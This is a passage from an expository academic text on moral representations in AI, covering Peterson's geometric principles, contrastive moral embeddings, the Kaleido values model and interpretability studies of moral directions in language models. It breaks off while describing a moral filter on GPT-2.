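Shrader-Frechette also criticises the evidence in the book, which came from philosophers and students who read case descriptions of 100 to 200 words. She argues these descriptions left out most of the morally relevant facts. The one on greenhouse gases covered sustainability but did not mention that poor countries have produced the least emissions and will suffer the most from them. Readers may therefore have chosen the sustainability principle because of what the description included.

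This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the results to locate real issues such as climate change, although the descriptions did not fully determine the answers. Shea reports that only 41% of the professional philosophers in Peterson's study applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson considers paradigmatic. Peterson suggests that this may be partly because many of them were Americans, who tend to be sceptical about climate change. Shea finds that unlikely, and it seems more plausible that the philosophers thought of considerations that the description omitted.

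### What 475 engineering students said

Verheyen and Peterson tested the objection with a larger survey of 475 students taking a compulsory engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University. They excluded students who failed attention checks, did not understand the instructions or admitted to making too little effort, which left 392.

Each student read ten cases, two for each principle. The researchers avoided obvious resemblances between the two cases for a principle, so one autonomy case was about internet censorship in China and the other about fracking in a Texas town. The students chose which of the five principles, or "none", should apply to each case, and rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs of cases from 1 to 7. The researchers told them to ignore accidental factual, physical or historical similarities but did not define moral similarity. In Survey A the students chose principles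 first, and in Survey B they rated similarity first, before seeing the principles.

The researchers averaged the ratings and subtracted each average from 8, so that similar pairs got small numbers. They then used multidimensional scaling, a method that looks for positions on a map whose distances match a table of dissimilarities as closely as possible. A measure called stress gives the remaining error:

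stress = √( Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² ),

where δᵢⱼ is the dissimilarity of cases i and j after the best linear rescaling and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map. Zero means a perfect fit. With three dimensions the stress was 0.088 in both surveys, just below the 0.092 that the researchers used as the cut-off for telling real structure from random numbers.

The two cases for each principle came out close together, even among students who had not yet seen the principles. That supports Peterson, because the instructions did not tell the students to group the cases this way. The cases for autonomy and fairness were distinct only on the three-dimensional map. The researchers acknowledge that one could take their overlap in two dimensions as a reason to have four principles instead of five.

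The students' choices of principle also followed the intended pattern, but some cases were much clearer than others.

| Case | Intended principle | Chose it, Survey A | Chose it, Survey B | Most common other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of *Challenger* | Precaution | 86% | 82% | None of the five |
| Internet censorship in China | Autonomy | 83% | 81% | Fairness |
| Broadband in North Dakota | Fairness | 65% | 66% | Cost-benefit |
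| SpaceX launchpad at Boca Chica | Fairness | 62% | 59% | Autonomy |
| Design improvements in cars | Cost-benefit | 58% | 68% | Precaution |
| Cost of CO₂ emissions | Cost-benefit | 46% | 55% | Sustainability |

On average, about 70% of the students chose the intended principle for any one case. Only 9% did so for all ten cases, but that is more than the 3% or so expected if their choices had been independent.

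The figures for similarity are harder to interpret. Verheyen and Peterson report that the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.99, which means that a second group of the same size should produce almost the same averages. Yet the average correlation between two individual students' ratings was only 0.29 in Survey A and 0.23 in Survey B. The two results are compatible because averaging removes individual differences. If the average correlation between people is r, the reliability of the average of n people is

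n r / (1 + (n − 1) r).

For the 173 students in Survey A and r = 0.29, the formula gives a reliability of 0.99. For half as many students it gives 0.97, the figure the researchers found when they split the sample. The formula predicts both figures from the weak correlation and the sample size alone, although the researchers take the split as a sign that the high reliability is not just a result of having many participants.

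The survey therefore shows that the students' judgements had something in common, which Shrader-Frechette's objection gave us reason to doubt, but not that they shared a single idea of moral similarity. If half of a group compared cases by fairness and the other half by risk of catastrophe, the average would be very stable but would describe nobody's view. A further analysis is some evidence against such an extreme split. The researchers fitted separate weights for each student, which stretch or shrink the dimensions of the common map, and no student had weights close to zero. But the map fitted students less well the more they disagreed with the intended principles.

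The map also depended on having two similar cases for each principle. When the researchers kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible sets of ratings were indistinguishable from a random arrangement. They conclude that most of the structure is local and comes from the strong resemblance within each pair. This is a problem in practice, because a new case such as the pesticide will often lie between paradigms, where the distances are less reliable. The survey did not test such cases, since the researchers had picked all ten of its cases to be typical of some principle.

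### A space of moral concerns

Peterson's method uses people's comparisons of a few cases. Park and colleagues built a space that can represent any sentence, because it starts from a language model's embeddings. They asked whether sentences about care, fairness and the other moral foundations already form separate groups in those embeddings, or whether a model needs human labels to separate them.

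The labels came from a published collection of 35,108 tweets about subjects such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. Between three and eight annotators had marked each tweet as non-moral or with any of ten moral elements, a virtue and a vice for each of the five foundations. Each tweet's final labels were those that a majority of its annotators had chosen.

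Park and colleagues trained the model on triples of tweets. In their example, the first tweet and the second, the positive example, are both labelled harm and betrayal. They chose the third, the negative example, by two rules, each used on half of the training data. Under the "opposite" rule, they chose a tweet about the corresponding virtues, here care and loyalty. Under the "outside" rule, they chose one about other foundations, such as a tweet about cheating and purity. Because so many tweets were non-moral, this produced only 5,304 triples.

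If **h**ᵢ is the embedding of the first tweet in triple i, **h**ᵢ⁺ that of the positive example and **h**ᵢ⁻ that of the negative one, training tries to reduce the loss

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(cos(**h**ᵢ, **h**ⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ].

The sum runs over all the triples the model processes together, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Park and colleagues set it to 0.1. Suppose there is only one triple, and its first tweet has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the positive example and 0.5 to the negative one. The fraction is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002.

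To see what had changed, the researchers computed the average cosine similarity between tweets labelled with one moral element and tweets labelled with another, for every pair of elements. They did this for the original model, a model trained on the same tweets without labels, and the model trained with labels. The table shows some of the results, multiplied by 100.

| Pair of labels | Original model | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
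|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and fairness | 29.7 | 25.1 | 77.9 |
| Harm and harm | 22.0 | 22.3 | 56.9 |
| Fairness and cheating | 17.5 | 20.4 | 34.6 |
| Fairness and harm | 16.9 | 18.7 | 12.7 |
| Care and cheating | 10.4 | 18.3 | 4.7 |
| Care and purity | 20.5 | 23.2 | 49.5 |
| Betrayal and subversion | 20.9 | 22.9 | 50.6 |

In the first two columns, two tweets about fairness are only a little more alike than a tweet about fairness and one about cheating, but in the third column they are far more alike. When the researchers plotted the embeddings, clear clusters for the moral elements appeared only after training with labels. The pattern also held for the tenth of the tweets kept out of training.

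A second test used words from a hand-compiled dictionary for Moral Foundations Theory. Park and colleagues sorted the words into ten groups by their embeddings, then measured the share of words that belonged to the most common moral element in their group. This share was 71% for the model trained with labels, 56% for the original model and 45% for the one trained without labels. In the original model, the words separated best into just two groups, which fits the single line from "do" to "don't" that Schramowski and colleagues found.

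Park and colleagues conclude that human labels are essential for a pluralist space. This is right for clusters that emerge on their own, but the original model's 56% suggests that it already had some information about the separate foundations. The random sets of verbs showed for BERT that embeddings can contain information that isn't their most obvious pattern. Researchers have used probes to look for directions that represent individual foundations in larger models.

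Compared with a right-or-wrong score, this space makes explicit which concerns a text raises, and it leaves the verdict open.

### Listing values, rights and duties

Ten moral elements are few compared with the reasons people give. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to generate moral considerations as free text. These are of three kinds: values, which are goods or ideals people pursue, such as honesty; rights, which are claims people have against others; and duties, which are obligations people have to others.

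Their model, called Kaleido for short, generates a consideration for a described action, rates its relevance, classifies it as supporting the action, opposing it or potentially doing either, and explains the connection. In the researchers' example, "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour of it. To produce a full list, Kaleido generates 100 candidates, then removes those with low relevance and near-duplicates, which usually leaves about eight.

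Kaleido's ratings change with the details of a situation. When the researchers gave it "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could count for or against the kiss. When they added that Marco doesn't agree, consent counted against it. When they wrote instead that Marco was sick, health became relevant and counted against it.

Kaleido learned from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 situations. The situations came from queries that people had typed into Delphi's public demo. GPT-4 wrote the values, rights and duties, the labels for support or opposition, and the explanations. Training a smaller model on the output of a larger one is called distillation.

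The researchers checked ValuePrism with several human studies. Three annotators judged each entry in a tenth of the dataset. All three marked the entry as good in 91% of cases and agreed with its label for support or opposition in 87%. The researchers also asked annotators to add anything that was missing, and they did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because thinking of a missing value takes a paid worker much more effort than approving the ones on the screen.

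Another study examined whose values the data represented. The researchers recruited 613 people in the United States, with particular attention to marginalised groups, and asked whether they agreed with 683 considerations across 100 situations. Responses did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between demographic groups. This suggests that large differences are unlikely, but some groups were too small to reveal modest ones (34 participants were Hispanic), and nobody outside the United States took part.

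People also preferred the lists from the largest version of Kaleido to GPT-4's in 58.3% of overall comparisons. Length seems to explain part of this modest lead. A smaller version beat GPT-4 on coverage 86.1% of the time when set to produce about eleven considerations, but only 27.4% of the time when set to produce five.

The effects of distillation are clearest in the relevance score. Kaleido learned relevance by distinguishing the considerations that GPT-4 had listed for a situation from those it had listed for other situations. Sorensen and colleagues say that the model is therefore closer to predicting what GPT-4 would mention than what people find relevant. They asked 18 people about each of 700 considerations. Kaleido's score correlated with the share of people who found a consideration relevant at 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about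 9% of the variation in that share.

Annotators could reject bad entries, but they only saw lists that GPT-4 had generated. If GPT-4 tends to describe situations in terms of autonomy and well-being, and rarely in terms of honour or piety, annotators checking one entry at a time may not notice. The researchers acknowledge that the data may be limited to the values of majority groups.

### From a list back to a verdict

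Sorensen and colleagues did not design Kaleido to pass judgement, but they show how to get a single score from it. For an action a,

V(a) = Σᵥ R(v|a) × V(v|a),

where v runs over the listed considerations, R(v|a) is the relevance of v, and V(v|a) is positive if v supports the action and negative if it opposes it. In the bear case, the child's life might have relevance 1 and value +1, and the bear's life relevance 1 and value −1. The total is still 0, but now anyone can look at the two terms behind it, and a user who wants to ignore one of them can set its weight to nothing.

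The researchers found that this extra information helps identify controversial cases. They measured the entropy of Kaleido's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over support, opposition and "either". High entropy predicted which scenarios in one dataset were morally ambiguous and which norms in another were controversial, although Kaleido had not been trained to predict ambiguity or controversy.

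The formula also has a serious weakness, because it counts overlapping considerations separately. In one of the paper's examples, "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido listed one consideration in favour, efficiency, and one that could go either way, the right to freedom of movement. It listed six against: safety, the right to safety, the right to life and physical integrity, rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws. If every relevance is 1, the total is −5. But three of the six are about safety and the other three about obeying the law, and counting each theme once changes the total to −1. If the phrase means driving at the speed limit, the law permits it, and the three legal considerations should not count against it at all.

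Relevance is also a poor measure of importance. When someone is deciding whether to miss a friend's wedding for work, the train fare might be clearly relevant but matter very little. Kaleido's formula has no separate number for how much a consideration matters.

This may be part of the reason Kaleido's verdicts were much less accurate than Delphi's. On the Social Chemistry part of the Norm Bank, Kaleido matched the labels 48.2% of the time without any training on them, only slightly more than the 46.7% from always giving the most common answer. A simple statistical adjustment raised this to 63%, compared with 78% for Delphi, which had trained on such labels. Identifying the considerations people might raise is evidently not enough to predict their conclusions.

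### Does adding dimensions make a representation neutral?

A moral space can seem fairer than a single score because it lets the user decide how to rank loyalty against fairness, or a bear's interests against a child's. This is an advantage, but someone still has to choose the dimensions, and that choice affects the answers.

Shrader-Frechette points out that Peterson says nothing about informed consent, a central value in medical ethics. Suppose we add it to his five principles in the pesticide example, with a paradigm at (4, 1) in which people are exposed to a health risk without being asked. This becomes the nearest paradigm to the pesticide case, at a distance of 1, so consent decides the case and neither costs nor precaution count. Lokhorst notes more generally that four or six principles would divide the space just as well as five. The geometry can't show that a principle is missing,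 because every point has a nearest paradigm.

The scale of each dimension matters too. If differences along the first coordinate count double, the pesticide case is 6 from the car case and 3.6 from *Challenger*, so precaution applies instead of cost-benefit. The weights that Verheyen and Peterson fitted allow for students stretching the dimensions differently, but a common map needs one set of proportions. The dimensions also come without names. Peterson interprets his as roughly freedom, uncertainty and time, though Shea wanted more argument for this interpretation.

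Park and colleagues' dimensions reflect choices about what counts as moral, even though they come from a psychological theory, which may look like a more neutral source. Their version of the theory has no place for liberty, so annotators had to put a tweet against government coercion under another heading or call it non-moral. The dataset also labelled a tweet non-moral when no other label had a majority. If three annotators all think that a tweet raises a moral issue but each chooses a different one, it can therefore count as raising none. In their rules for building triples, Park and colleagues also chose to put care and harm on opposite sides, which produced a space that separates virtues from vices. If they had treated care and harm as similar because they belong to the same foundation, the same tweets would have produced a space organised by topic.

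Kaleido can generate thousands of different considerations, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of dimensions, but its framework is still not neutral between moral theories. A utilitarian holds that only well-being ultimately matters and that rights and duties are useful because they promote it, so for a utilitarian, listing the right to safety alongside safety counts the same thing twice. Sorensen and colleagues say they take no hard stance on whether value pluralism is true, but a model that gives every right and duty its own term in a sum is built as if pluralism were true.

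One possible reply is to choose dimensions that nearly everyone accepts. DeepMind (2020) suggested that AI developers might look for an overlapping consensus between the moral beliefs of people around the world. It considered human rights especially promising because they have wide international support and can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. ValuePrism does well by this standard, since Sorensen and colleagues found matches in it for 97.5% of the rights they extracted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

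A list with broad support is better than one that a few researchers made up, but people who agree on the list can still disagree about what its items mean and which should take priority. Given the case of a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut him off, Kaleido listed safety as a reason for honking and the right to safety as a reason against. *AWOSE*, a paper on including ethical analysis in engineering projects, warns against treating ethical dimensions as objective, absolute or stable, because people understand words such as "privacy" and "justice" differently and morality changes over time. It recommends using the dimensions mainly to start discussions among a diverse group. This is much easier than using them to decide cases, because a group can notice that a dimension is missing and add it.

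More dimensions make the value choices easier to find. A critic can object that consent is missing from Peterson's list, but would struggle to tell from Delphi's "It's okay" whether anyone had considered consent. This advantage depends on each dimension measuring what its name suggests. In Park and colleagues' space, care and purity are unusually close. The researchers found that "god" was a common word in tweets under both labels, especially in messages about relief after Hurricane Sandy, so the closeness may reflect shared vocabulary rather than a relationship between the two concerns.

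## What the representations respond to

Any moral direction may track something that is only correlated with people's moral judgements. The line from "torture" to "cuddle", for example, may track pleasantness. High accuracy does not rule this out. Children's shoe sizes predict how well they read because both increase with age, but shoe size is a poor test of literacy, and giving children larger shoes would not improve their reading.

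Researchers can run three separate tests:

- Decodability: can a probe or a projection recover the moral label of new examples from the model's internal numbers?
- Specificity: does the score respond to moral differences more than to others, such as the difference between polite and rude?
- Causal use: does changing the representation inside the model change its moral answers, and by more than a similar change elsewhere would?

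Shoe size passes only the decodability test. A part of a model that contributes to every kind of value judgement, from murder to table manners, would pass the causal use test for morality but fail the specificity test.

Four studies from 2026 run these tests in different combinations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* look for a separate direction for each moral foundation. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) ask whether models keep moral goodness apart from good grammar and high prices. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) compare moral judgements with other judgements of conduct, with and without the word "morally" in the prompt.

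| Study | Models | Comparison with moral material | Change inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing Moral Foundations* | 14, with 7 to 70 billion weights | Breaches of social convention | Adding foundation directions |
| *How Language Models Organize* | 3, all from one developer | Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic | Preliminary checks without controls |
| Cho and colleagues | About 30 for ratings, fewer for activations | Grammar and price | Reversing the moral direction |
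| Liga and colleagues | 14, with 1 to 14 billion weights | Prudence, etiquette, aesthetics, evidence, and plain description | Copying or removing the output of single components |

### Decoding is the easiest test to pass

*How Language Models Organize* used 40 pairs of sentences for each of six moral foundations. Each pair had a moral sentence and a neutral one matched to it in length, structure and topic. For every foundation, a probe trained on 32 pairs reached 100% accuracy on the other eight at one or more layers of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

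Eight pairs make only 16 test sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is statistically compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. The probes were also nearly perfect at the first layer, where the probed model has done little to combine the words of a sentence, so they can probably get most of the answers from vocabulary alone. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentences from handwritten examples, and if its sentences about loyalty share a style, a probe can learn to detect that style rather than loyalty.

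*Tracing Moral Foundations* uses a harder test. The researchers computed each foundation's direction from about 200 one-sentence scenarios, most of which GPT-5-mini wrote. They subtracted the average activations for scenarios about social convention from the average for scenarios about the foundation. Then they projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto these directions. Posts about a foundation scored higher on average than the comparison posts for all five foundations, in all seven base models (models trained only to predict text).

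The separation is quite weak. In the median base model, a random post about authority scores higher than a random comparison post about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For loyalty the figure is 56%. Even the best base model averages only 66% across the foundations. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from whichever layer separated the posts best. The paper calls the axes "highly separable", which seems too strong for posts that people actually wrote. It also describes the comparison posts both as "Social Norm" posts and as non-moral ones, so it is unclear how many involve breaches of convention. If few do, the Reddit results are evidence of decodability but little evidence of specificity.

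### What the foundation directions share

The six directions in *How Language Models Organize* have an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another. To see what this means, suppose each direction is a mixture of one common component **s** and a component **u**ᵢ of its own, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other:

**m**ᵢ = √c **s** + √(1 − c) **u**ᵢ.

The cosine similarity of any two such directions is c. A value of 0.26 therefore means that the common component accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length, and the rest is specific to that foundation.

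The researcher built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average similarity was 0.013, and he concludes that the component shared by the moral directions is specific to morality relative to this set. But tense and topic are not closely related, while care and fairness are both parts of morality. Directions for six emotions or six sports would be a fairer comparison, and they might also share a sizeable component. The researcher acknowledges that the shared moral component could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional, and he did not run the control that would settle this.

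The choice of neutral sentences strongly affects the measured similarity. When he compared six non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences, instead of giving each concept its own matched set, their average similarity rose to 0.53, twice the 0.26 for the moral directions. The moral directions used matched sentences, so this effect does not explain their similarity. But a designer who compares morally loaded sentences with unmatched neutral ones could find a strong "moral" component that has nothing to do with morality.

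The study found no evidence of Moral Foundations Theory's division into individualizing foundations (counting liberty among them) and binding ones, but its test could not have reached the usual significance threshold of 0.05. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value would be 0.10 even if the predicted division fitted best. The predicted division ranked no higher than fourth at any layer of OLMo-2 1B.

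*Tracing Moral Foundations* also departs from the theory, but in a different way. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and in all 14 the direction meant to distinguish loyalty from authority barely separated posts about the two. Sanctity was isolated from the other foundations in 12 models, and care was also fairly isolated. In *How Language Models Organize*, by contrast, care and sanctity were the most consistent pair. The studies used different models, sentences and measures of distance, so we cannot tell which of these caused the disagreement. The disagreement is still a reason not to assume that either arrangement holds for language models in general.

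### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

Cho and colleagues tested specificity by varying moral and grammatical value independently. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, then made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. One group of people rated the 68 sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, with about 41 ratings per sentence. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so people had little trouble distinguishing morality from grammar.

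Several models did much worse at rating grammar independently of morality. The correlation between their moral and grammatical ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 for Gemma 2 9B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". Large proprietary models did not show this effect in their ratings.

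Gemma 3 27B confused morality with grammar mostly when it rated grammar. Its grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with people's moral ratings. Its moral ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with people's moral ratings and 0.06 with their grammar ratings, so checking only the moral ratings would have missed the problem.

Immoral sentences and ungrammatical ones are both unusual, which could explain the correlation even if the model does not confuse moral value with grammaticality. The researchers checked this with sentences that were about equally predictable to the model at each level of grammaticality, and the correlation was still 0.40.

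In a second set of sentences, the researchers kept the 17 actions and added an irrelevant object, such as a $25 or $7,500 watch worn by a nurse at a kidney donation. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and at 0.30 or less with the object's price. Some proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 nano, also showed the effect. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about grammar, because the researchers compared the models' ratings with retail prices, not with ratings from people. A person rating the economic value of a whole sentence might reasonably count the kidney as well as the watch.

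The internal representations showed a similar overlap. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions on the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75. For the moral and economic directions, the correlation was positive in early layers and strongly negative (−0.80) at a later one. A moral score can therefore correlate positively or negatively with price, depending on which layer a designer reads it from.

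To test causal use, Cho and colleagues changed the activations as the model rated the sentences. If **m** is the moral direction and **h** the activations, the change is

**h**′ = **h** − 2(**h** · **m**)**m**.

Subtracting (**h** · **m**)**m** once would remove the moral component. Subtracting it twice reverses the component, so an action that scored −1 now scores 1. The researchers reversed the component because removing it did not give reliable results in their validation tests.

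In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the reversal reduced the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of moral scenarios. It also made the model's grammar ratings more accurate, and at the best layer it raised the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the sizes of animals, showed no consistent change. This is fairly good evidence that the moral direction affects other judgements. However, the researchers reversed the moral information rather than removing it, so the results don't quite show that removing it repairs those judgements, as they suggest it does.

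### Moral content or the word "morally"

Grammar and price are rather distant from morality, so a stricter control would use other judgements of what people do. For example, a risky shortcut is unwise and interrupting a speaker is rude, but neither is necessarily immoral. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground" differ morally, while "Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it" and "Trusting a surprising statistic before citing it" differ in respect for evidence.

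Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing what kind of difference the researchers intended. The researchers kept 227: 80 moral pairs, 107 about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence, and 40 in which nobody's conduct is at issue. They wrote down their hypotheses and planned analyses before running any model on the new pairs. This makes the study the most careful test of specificity among the four.

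The researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" but replaced one head's output with its output for the "comforting" version. They scored the model's answer as the total probability of 14 approving next words minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. If the answer became more favourable, the head carried part of the difference between mocking and comforting.

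In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads (86%) had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. Nearly every head had larger effects on the moral pairs, so this count doesn't show that those heads are specifically moral. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. Suppose a head moves the answer by 0.04 on a moral pair, where all heads' effects total 0.20, and by 0.02 on an etiquette pair, where they total 0.10. Its raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but its share is 20% on both.

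For each model, Liga and colleagues chose the ten heads that seemed most moral on an earlier set of pairs. On new pairs, these heads' share of the effect was about the same for moral judgements as for other judgements of conduct, so the heads were not specific to morality. The ratio of the two shares, pooled over all 14 models, was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. The heads do affect the models' answers. Removing their output reduced the models' preference for the better version by between a fifth and a quarter, for moral and other judgements alike. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% when ten random heads were removed.

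The results for sparse features are more worrying for anyone who wants to label parts of a model as moral. A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something a person could name. Liga and colleagues found 91 features at one layer of Llama 3.2 1B that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, and then swapped the last words of the prompts.

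| Subject of the prompt | Ending | Average activation of the features |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | Its original neutral ending | 0.001 |
| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

These features mostly detect the word "morally". They activate on a sentence about the weather if its ending contains that word, but hardly respond to a sentence about cruelty without it. The autoencoders in this study captured little of the difference between the paired sentences, so they could have missed features that respond to moral content.

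*Tracing Moral Foundations* chose the sparse features closest to the foundation directions. GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated each feature most, and people with expertise in the theory checked the descriptions. Some features in Llama 3.1 8B look apt, such as one under care for graphic descriptions of suffering. Others seem to respond to a topic or a word. One under authority responds to mentions of assistants, including an assistant professor, and one under care responds to advice on preventing cavities in children. A designer could use these features to detect that a text is about universities or dentistry, but not to tell whether anyone in it acted well.

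The models contain some specifically moral information. Liga and colleagues gave each model five example sentences, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". In 81% to 92% of cases, the model gave the word for the annotators' chosen standard the highest probability of the five. The researchers also removed or exchanged the direction linked to moral words in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11% and affected the other pairs less or not at all. This contribution is small compared with that of the shared heads.

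### Steering towards a foundation

*Tracing Moral Foundations* tested whether the direction for each foundation affects a model's answers. It steered the model's activations along that direction, by up to 20% of their usual length, and measured the change in answers to a standard questionnaire about the foundation. Answers moved steadily in the intended direction for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. In the 11 models checked, steering within this range lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points, so it had not simply broken the models.

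For each combination, the researchers picked the layer with the steepest positive response among those where the response was nearly linear. The 68 successes therefore show only that nearly every model has at least one layer where steering works. Steering that made a model rate everything higher would also have counted as a success. Ruling this out would require steering along random directions, with the same freedom to choose a layer, and checking the answers about the other foundations.

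A further experiment is more informative because it tested for both increases and decreases. The researchers steered models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire, about general values. They predicted that concern for others would rise and that attachment to tradition and conformity would fall. Across six such outcomes and 14 models, the change was in the predicted direction 76% of the time.

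Steering towards care should make a model describe itself as more liberal, but only 4 of the 14 models did so. Six described themselves as more conservative, and four hardly changed. The main text nonetheless presents the experiment as finding the expected link between moral foundations and conservatism. The researchers suggest that a single question gives a noisy measure, and that later training teaches models not to state political views. But four of the seven base models, which had no such training, described themselves as more conservative.

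The steering results in *How Language Models Organize* are even weaker. The researcher calls them preliminary because he did not compare them with steering in random directions, and the largest effects came from pushing activations well outside their normal range.

### Matching verdicts and moral competence

Even if a representation passed all three tests and the model's verdicts matched people's, the model might still be bad at working out what matters in a situation. In most test scenarios, the relevant facts are already picked out. The sentence "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" contains almost nothing except morally relevant facts, whereas somebody reading a hospital's email archive would have to notice that the medication was counterfeit.

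In 2025, Kilov and colleagues examined this difference in two experiments that compared six language models with non-experts and professional philosophers. They assessed whether participants identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a coherent judgement and noticed when they needed more information. The models generally did better than the non-experts on standard scenarios, which state the relevant features. When the researchers hid those features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. Newer models may have closed the gap, but a high score on short scenarios without irrelevant details would not show that they had.

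Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that evaluate models in this area, and they also distinguish between matching verdicts and moral competence. The distinction applies to probes too. Nearly all the material in the four studies of internal representations consists of single sentences or short phrases that explicitly include the morally important words.

### Whose moral view does a working probe measure?

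If a probe works, its designer can infer that the model's activations contain information that predicts certain labels on examples like those in the test. The labels may come from annotators, from psychologists who wrote the scenarios, or from another language model. A probe for care trained on sentences Claude wrote most directly measures what Claude tends to write when asked for a sentence about care.

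*How Language Models Organize* tests how much the source of the examples matters. The researcher recomputed the foundation directions from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and validated, and compared them with the directions from Claude's sentences. The cosine similarity between directions for the same foundation ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Random directions in a space of this size usually have a similarity within 0.03 of zero, so the agreement is probably real. But with the same method, at a nearby layer, directions for different foundations had an average similarity of 0.41 when they all came from Claude's sentences. On these figures, the care direction from Claude's sentences looks more like the fairness direction from those sentences than like the care direction from the psychologists' scenarios. Some of this difference must be noise, since there were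 only five scenarios per foundation, but a designer cannot assume that two probes with the same name measure the same thing.

A probe can also stop working when the text or the model changes. Probes for authority and loyalty trained on plain statements classified short stories about dilemmas with close to chance accuracy. Their directions still ranked moral texts above neutral ones more than 90% of the time, but the cut-off between the two had moved. *Tracing Moral Foundations* found that, averaged over the foundations, a third of the layers in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B ranked the posts in the wrong order, compared with only 4% in the version further trained as an assistant. A designer who reads a moral score from one version of a model would need to recheck it after every update.

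These results don't identify a particular group's morality, because most of the test cases are ones on which groups agree. Liga and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five annotators chose the intended version as better. Cho and colleagues built their moral direction from extremes, such as smuggling clean water into a war zone and detonating a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. Both choices are sensible for testing whether a moral direction exists. But a pacifist and a general would both condemn mocking a crying child, so a probe that classifies it as wrong could encode either person's view. To find out whose view it encodes, the designer would have to test it on a question that divides them, such as conscription, and see whose answers it predicts.

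## Moral representations as inputs to agents and dialogue systems

A program can act on a moral score even if nobody is sure what the score measures. Developers have connected such scores to text generators, game-playing agents, chatbots and a robot, and the results depend a good deal on where the score enters the system. In the table, s(x) is a moral score for a text or action x, where higher is better, and f(x) is a classifier's rating of how immoral x is.

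| Use | What the system does with the score |
|---|---|
| Filter | Discards every candidate with s(x) below a threshold t |
| Re-ranker | Picks the candidate with the highest s(x) |
| Penalty on action values | Subtracts a fixed amount from the estimated value of any action with f(x) above a threshold τ, just before the agent chooses |
| Training reward | Subtracts an amount from the agent's reward after such an action, so that it learns to avoid similar ones |
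| Conversation | States a moral judgement, gives reasons for it, or revises it when a user objects |

A developer can add a filter or a re-ranker to a finished model without changing the model, whereas training with a reward does change it.

### A filter on GPT-2

Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral direction to filter the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the filter intervenes at each step:

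1. GPT-2 proposes its most probable next tokens.
2. The system attaches each token to the whole text so far and scores the result on the moral direction.
3. The system removes every token whose text scores below the threshold t. It always keeps at least five tokens, whatever their scores, so that GPT-2 can continue.
4. GPT-2 samples its next token from those that remain.

Because the filter scores the whole text, it can catch an offensive combination of harmless words, which a list of banned words cannot.

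The researchers tested the filter on 100,000 sentence openings from a published testbed, some of which were already toxic. GPT-2 completed each opening ten times, and a commercial tool rated how likely each completion was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The table shows how often at least one of the ten completions was toxic.

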